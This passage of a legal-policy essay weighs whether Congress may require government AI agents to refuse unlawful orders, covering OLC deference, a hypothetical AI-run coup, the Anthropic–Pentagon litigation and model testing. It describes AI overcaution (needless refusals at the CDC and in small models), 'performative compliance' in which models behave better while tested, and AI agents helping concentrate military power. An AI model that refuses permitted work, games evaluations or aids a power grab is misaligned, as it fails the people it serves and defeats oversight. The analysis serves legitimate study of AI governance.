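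One reply is that no president has authority to order a crime, so an agent that refuses an illegal order takes no power from him. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that under ordinary agency law, agents have no duty to obey unlawful orders. But this reply works only if the agent is right about the law. Some agents will mistakenly refuse lawful orders and stop the president from doing something he was entitled to do.

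Software also holds no office. *Slaughter* concerned an officer whom a statute kept in place against the president's will, but a president can switch off an AI agent at any time and give its work to a human. The mandate would then be a rule about which tools the government may use, and Congress regularly makes such rules. This argument weakens as fewer humans are left to do the work. If an agency has replaced nearly all of its investigators with AI agents, handing the work to a human may be impossible in practice, and an agent's refusal would then stop the president from getting it done. A court that asked, as in *Morrison*, how far the law interferes with the president's work could reasonably count that against the mandate.

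Congress could address this difficulty by paying for enough human staff to take over when an agent refuses, or by letting a named official override the refusal in writing. An override weakens the safeguard, since a president might find an official willing to sign, but it would still be worth including because that official, unlike the agent, could go to prison for a crime.

Defenders of the mandate can add that Congress need not pay for tools it considers dangerous. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, noted in a separate opinion that Congress can still use appropriations to influence how presidents use the powers it has delegated to them. But Congress cannot use money to impose a rule that the Constitution forbids it to enact directly. After *Slaughter*, it presumably could not fund the FTC on the condition that the president never fire a commissioner. In *United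 States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down part of a spending law that cut off the salaries of three named officials accused of subversion. Writing the mandate as a spending condition therefore improves its political chances more than its legal ones.

### Who interprets the law for the executive branch?

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves raise an objection that is harder to answer. Presidents can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. They usually leave this to the attorney general, who delegates much of it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose opinions the rest of the branch treats as binding. Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), made the president and the attorney general the authoritative interpreters of law for the branch and barred its employees from advancing contrary interpretations.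 The order sets out a policy of "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch" and requires even independent agencies to send significant regulations to the president's office for review (Federal Register, 2025).

The constitutional argument behind the order is that carrying out a statute requires deciding what it means. *Slaughter* quotes an earlier ruling's statement that interpreting a law in order to implement it is "the very essence of 'execution'". If AI agents act on their own reading of a statute instead of OLC's, the president no longer decides how the government executes it. The agents' reading might also reflect the training choices of a private company or the views of whoever wrote the government's test, and voters chose neither.

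Some presidents might not accept an agent that follows the courts either. Departmentalism is the view that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself and need not always defer to the courts. When Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832, he argued that the bank was unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court had upheld it thirteen years earlier. A departmentalist president could say that an agent built to predict judges' decisions gives the judiciary control over the executive branch.

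Executive Order 14215 itself is not much of an obstacle. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, and the order's restriction applies to employees, which AI agents are not. Under departmentalism, every branch may interpret the Constitution, so Congress may also do so when it decides what to fund. And a president who knows that his order is illegal, as when President Palmer tells military agents to kill his opponent, is not offering a legal interpretation for the agents to respect.

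The objection is much stronger when OLC has written a serious opinion on an unsettled question. The current Court would probably strike down a law requiring agents to follow their own view in such cases. Congress could avoid most of the conflict by requiring agents to refuse only when they would clearly violate one of a short list of laws. This limit would suit a proposal that already focuses on the most important laws.

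### Military agents

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. A president could argue that Congress may declare and fund a war but may not direct the fighting, and that a rule about when military agents must refuse an order would direct the fighting. An agent that stopped mid-operation over a doubtful legal point could get soldiers killed.

But Congress has its own military powers, including the power to raise armies and make rules for them. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. The Posse Comitatus Act still bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. In the *Flying Fish* case, the Supreme Court held a captain liable for following executive instructions that went beyond a statute.

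The safest mandate would copy the human soldier's duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. Requiring AI agents to refuse to fight in a war that Congress had not authorized would be much riskier. Soldiers have no right to refuse on that ground, so the president would have less control over his software than over his troops. O'Keefe mostly avoids this problem, since the only military uses among his examples are domestic.

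Legal limits on military AI could also strengthen the president's command. Rozenshtein describes an American system that detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. Using authority that officials delegated in advance, it disables the attacker's military networks and air defenses within three minutes, and the president learns about it at breakfast. If a statute let only the president order such counterattacks, and the system had to obey that statute, she would have made the decision herself.

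### Justice Jackson's three categories

Courts often analyze conflicts like this using the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. It is uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

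A president who deployed an AI system that Congress had approved under O'Keefe's plan would be in the strongest position. If no statute addressed obedient agents, a president who deployed them would be in an uncertain middle position, although he might claim that Congress authorized them by giving his agencies money for software. A president who used AI henchmen after Congress had mandated law-following agents would be in the weakest position.

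Presidents sometimes win even when their power is at its lowest. Trump defied a statute when he fired Slaughter, and he won because the Court considered the removal power his alone. Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has now overruled, was the only example Jackson gave of a case in which a president's power was that low. But the majority cited *Youngstown* as evidence that the president is "not all powerful", so Jackson's framework survives.

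It is very hard to argue that the Constitution gives presidents an exclusive power to use AI agents that commit crimes. Presidents have a more plausible claim to exclusive power to settle unclear legal questions within the executive branch, or to direct troops in battle. A mandate that agents follow the law would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge if it covered only clear violations and left humans available to do the work, but it might well fail if it let agents overrule the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on disputed questions.

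### An AI model of the president's preferences

A president who wins the right to fire officials still lacks practical control over nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein argues that AI could make unitary control practical for the first time. In his scenario, White House staff would train a model on the president's speeches, social media posts and executive orders, and keep it accurate by showing him a sample of its decisions. Agencies would check every memo and recommendation against the model. It could also produce a presidential opinion on subjects he had never considered, such as the labeling of organic food.

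Goldsmith, a law professor who once led OLC, doubted that a model could predict a president so well. He mentioned a second American strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that a model would help least with such prominent decisions. It would matter more for routine ones, such as scoring asylum applications, where it would have to meet the much easier standard of reflecting the president's wishes better than the current staff do.

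In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects a different system to matter more: a single model that gathers information from across the government and advises the president directly. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which he thinks do not legally bind the president. He suggests that Congress could fund such a model on the condition that it keeps the records the Presidential Records Act requires. This condition would be easier to defend than a law-following mandate because it would not stop the president from carrying out any decision.

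The preference model has a serious democratic argument in its favor. Voters elect the president, not the civil service, and an employee who quietly delays a lawful policy frustrates their choice. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Slaughter*, writing that voters need to know whom to blame. Goldsmith asked why anyone should call the result a dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein answered that engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that constraint and that Congress might not impose it. He added that Congress and the civil service may also express the public's will.

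Another weakness of the accountability argument is that the president would not have made most of the decisions. If a model approves a wetlands rule he has never heard of, he can blame the model, and voters learn little about his judgment. DiNapoli notes that OLC thinks a president may not delegate some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill. Most agency decisions are not of that kind, so the Constitution may well allow the preference model even if it makes presidents less accountable.

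Law-following agents trained on the president's preferences would carry out his lawful orders without the delays and quiet resistance that presidents now complain about. He would have more control over the executive branch than any of his predecessors, which makes it harder to argue that a mandate would weaken the presidency. But the mandate would not limit the concentration of lawful power that worries Rozenshtein. O'Keefe's plan could limit it in the areas the plan protects, because Congress would be free to reject a system even if it obeyed every law.

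## Who decides what is lawful when the agent and the president disagree?

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a General Rennick, who commands an Army corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through a single AI system that can direct every machine without human help. He tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to send the corps to Washington, secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters. To support the order, he shows it an OLC memorandum, received through verified channels, concluding that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use troops at home in some emergencies. The AI finds the legal reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the act. It does not know that the new head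 of OLC is an associate of Rennick.

Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, asks whether the AI should proceed. If it obeys, it may help with a coup that the Supreme Court might consider illegal, but refusing would put its own legal judgment above that of the office whose opinions bind the executive branch.

The answer depends on how the AI decides what the law is. *Law-Following AI* considers having an agent use its own legal judgment or predict what a court would hold. An agent could also defer to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), or it could refuse only clearly unlawful orders, as soldiers must, but the article does not propose either rule.

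### The agent's own judgment

An agent that relied on its own judgment would rightly refuse Rennick's order, but it would also refuse lawful orders whenever its legal reasoning went wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and threaten the stability of the legal system by acting on them. The law may have no definite answer to some questions. It would also be hard to tell whether an agent had honestly tried to interpret the law or had merely produced an excuse.

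A human lawyer's mistakes mostly affect one office, while thousands of copies of an agent could make the same mistake at once. Someone would also have to choose how the agent interprets the law. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should be a textualist, who concentrates on a statute's words, or a purposivist, who gives more weight to what it was meant to achieve. Judges have argued about this for decades, and whoever trained or tested the agents would decide it for the whole government.

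### A prediction of what a court would hold

O'Keefe and colleagues find prediction more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to judges, whose authority to interpret the law most American lawyers accept. Under this rule, Rennick's agent would almost certainly refuse to jam Congress's communications, since no court is likely to approve of it.

However, the agent would have to ignore some ways the government could win a case. A court might rule for the government because someone had bribed a judge, hidden evidence or lied under oath, and a president might pardon the offender. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent may not count on any of this, because none of it makes the conduct legal. Federal judges already face a similar restriction. When they apply state law and the state's courts have not settled a question, they predict how the state's highest court would rule, and they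 may not base that prediction on a justice's willingness to take bribes. Rennick's agent would need to go further. If the coup succeeded, judges might be too frightened to rule against it, so the agent should predict how they would rule if they could decide freely.

Predicting what courts will do works badly for questions that no court will hear. Many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a judge, often because nobody has standing to sue. An agent asked to help fight a war that Congress had not authorized might correctly predict that a court would dismiss any lawsuit, but a dismissal would not make the war lawful. The agent could instead ask how judges would rule if they had to decide, but it would have few precedents to guide it and would mostly be using its own judgment again.

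A bare prediction also comes without reasons. An official whose order the agent refuses needs to know why, to correct the order or challenge the refusal. Training agents on past cases may not fully solve this problem, because judges often leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report.

### Deference to the Office of Legal Counsel

An agent that always deferred to OLC would send the corps to Washington, but deference has advantages in less dramatic cases. OLC already answers many questions that never reach a court, and it works for an elected president who has a plausible constitutional claim to settle unclear legal questions within the executive branch. If two agencies disagreed about an ambiguous grant program, agents that followed OLC would at least treat applicants consistently.

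If agents deferred absolutely to the legal opinions of one small office, however, controlling that office would be nearly as valuable as controlling the army. A president who wanted to give illegal orders could appoint a loyal lawyer to write whatever memoranda the agents required. Human officers who received a bad memorandum might still refuse to carry out the orders.

Rennick's agent could also accept OLC's interpretation but question whether Rennick has the authority to order the deployment. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, who must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. An opinion that a deployment would be lawful doesn't show that the president has ordered one. The agent could therefore keep the corps where it is until the president confirmed the order. This would stop Rennick unless the president was part of the plot.

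### Refusing only clearly unlawful orders

Without the memorandum, any soldier would have a duty to refuse Rennick's order. The memorandum makes the deployment look more defensible, although no plausible reading of the Insurrection Act covers jamming Congress's communications. An agent that refused only clearly unlawful orders might therefore decline to jam the signals but still send the corps, giving Rennick most of what he wanted.

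A more careful plotter would divide the plan into smaller orders. He might move the corps to a base near Washington, later tell it to guard certain buildings, and finally restrict who could enter them. Each order might look lawful when it arrived, and the agent would have to work out the plan for itself.

It is also uncertain who must find an order clearly illegal. An agent that has read every published case may find an order obviously illegal when an ordinary officer could not tell. If Congress let agents refuse whenever they were confident that an order was illegal, they would refuse more often as their legal skill improved, and the rule would come to resemble one that let them exercise independent judgment. Congress could avoid this by letting agents refuse only orders that a reasonable officer would recognize as illegal.

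Refusing only clearly unlawful orders is still probably the best of these rules for most government work, because it leaves honest legal disputes to people. It would work better if agents treated OLC's opinions as strong but not conclusive evidence, and if they waited for confirmation from a second official before doing anything drastic and irreversible. But a delay of several hours during a real insurrection could get people killed.

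### One judge and every agent

If agents follow the courts, a single judge could become extremely powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a district judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent interprets a law. Even if all judges were honest, this would magnify the effects of one judge's mistakes or unusual legal philosophy. It would also give people a strong reason to pressure judges.

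One proposal is that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear any dispute about the law that applies to government AI agents. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because the decisions need unusually broad public acceptance.

Randomly selecting a panel of judges would prevent litigants from picking a sympathetic one, and a panel is less likely than a single judge to adopt an eccentric interpretation. But the panel's mistakes would still affect every agent, and it probably couldn't meet in time to stop a corps already on the road. A developer could also change that many agents at once by retraining a model, and an agency could do so by rewriting the test for lawful behavior, both without a public hearing.

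### Abuses that remain legal

Even an agent that always interpreted the law correctly would not prevent every abuse. O'Keefe conceded in 2026 that law-following AI cannot, on its own, stop AI systems from exploiting loopholes, because using a loophole is legal by definition.

In an extreme example, Davidson imagines a future in which machines carry out all of the US military's orders, but thousands of officers each control a different part of the force, so nobody can use all of it without their cooperation. An AI system then receives a lawful order to connect everything to one terminal. A law-following agent would build the terminal, even though whoever held it, including a thief, could direct the entire military.

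One response is to have agents follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that this would work. An agent that follows only the wording will look for the nearest strategy the wording permits, even if it defeats the law's purpose. An agent that follows the purpose has to make moral and social judgments, which brings back the disagreements about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. This dilemma is real but somewhat overstated, because judges often infer a statute's purpose from its text and history, which is a much narrower task than deciding what is good. In Davidson's example, though, there may be no statute whose purpose the terminal would defeat.

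O'Keefe relies instead on his plan for Congress to approve sensitive systems one at a time. This might catch a system that was too willing to help concentrate power, but only if legislators recognized the danger before approving the system.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government is already in court over whether an AI company may limit how the military uses its model. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of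 them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. On February 24, he told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

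Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. The government had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, but had backed away from that claim by the time of the ruling. Anthropic had set its limits in writing but could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department was using Claude. Lin added that the department remained free to choose a different vendor.

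On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute 2–1. That law defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its operation. Anthropic argued that this definition referred to hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority required no bad motive. The judges interpreted "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.

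Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this made a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable. She thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. Her reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, since sabotage and malicious functions both involve intent to harm.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court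 has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute concerns a vendor's terms, and no law required Claude to refuse anything. Anthropic also wanted to prevent some uses that might be legal, whereas a law-following agent would refuse only illegal ones. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over *lawful* military uses. This objection to Anthropic's terms is reasonable, but it hardly applies to an agent that refuses to commit crimes. In principle, an agency could insist on "any lawful use" and still buy law-following agents. But the phrase does not specify who decides which uses are lawful, and in practice the department will decide unless someone can take it to court.

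The appeals ruling could nevertheless discourage developers from voluntarily building law-following agents. If a vendor's motives are irrelevant, the department might argue that a vendor who trains a model to refuse certain orders is also "denying" it the use of the system. That argument would be much weaker if Congress required agents to follow the law, because the vendor would be obeying a statute.

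### Do current models refuse unlawful orders?

Language models now know a great deal of law. GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams that researchers gave it in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades, according to O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning. But a model can recognize that an order is illegal and still carry it out. Researchers have paid less attention to that problem, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that work on AI alignment has generally overlooked law.

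*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It tested whether users could exploit twelve models' obedience and whether the models would accept correction. Seven were fully compliant, which made them easy to stop but easy to exploit. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted correction without being exploitable. A government would want both qualities, since officials must be able to switch off an agent that has misread the law. But the benchmark measures compliance with instructions in general, so a good score does not show that a model can tell a lawful order from an unlawful one.

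In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), unverifiable claims of legal authority unexpectedly made four small models more likely to refuse harmless requests in five sensitive categories. The effect was much stronger in French than in German. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a similar setup using models with at most about eight billion parameters, small enough for a law office to run on its own computer. The results may not apply to the much larger models that a government would probably use for important work, but they suggest that a model's reaction to a claim of authority can be a poor guide to whether the request is legitimate.

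Models can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A model that does this might also obey an illegal order that looked enough like an official regulation, but that would need to be tested separately.

Needless refusals have already caused trouble in government. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly with the government to fix the problem.

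None of these experiments tested whether a model would recognize and refuse an illegal order from a government official. A direct test could use pairs of orders that differed only in whether they were legal, and attach a misleading OLC memorandum to some of them. It would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, since otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

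Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark to measure how well models comply with the law and whether their behavior changes with the situation, but has not run it. Even a good benchmark might be misleading, because capable models can recognize when they are being tested and behave better until the test ends. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and argues that nobody can yet reliably guarantee lawful behavior in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods cannot ensure it.

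The objection applies to any attempt to make AI safe, but it is especially serious for a law-following mandate that relies on a test before deployment, because an agent that obeyed the law only while being tested would pass. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do. For government agents, the monitors would need some independence from the president, who could otherwise tell them to ignore violations he ordered.
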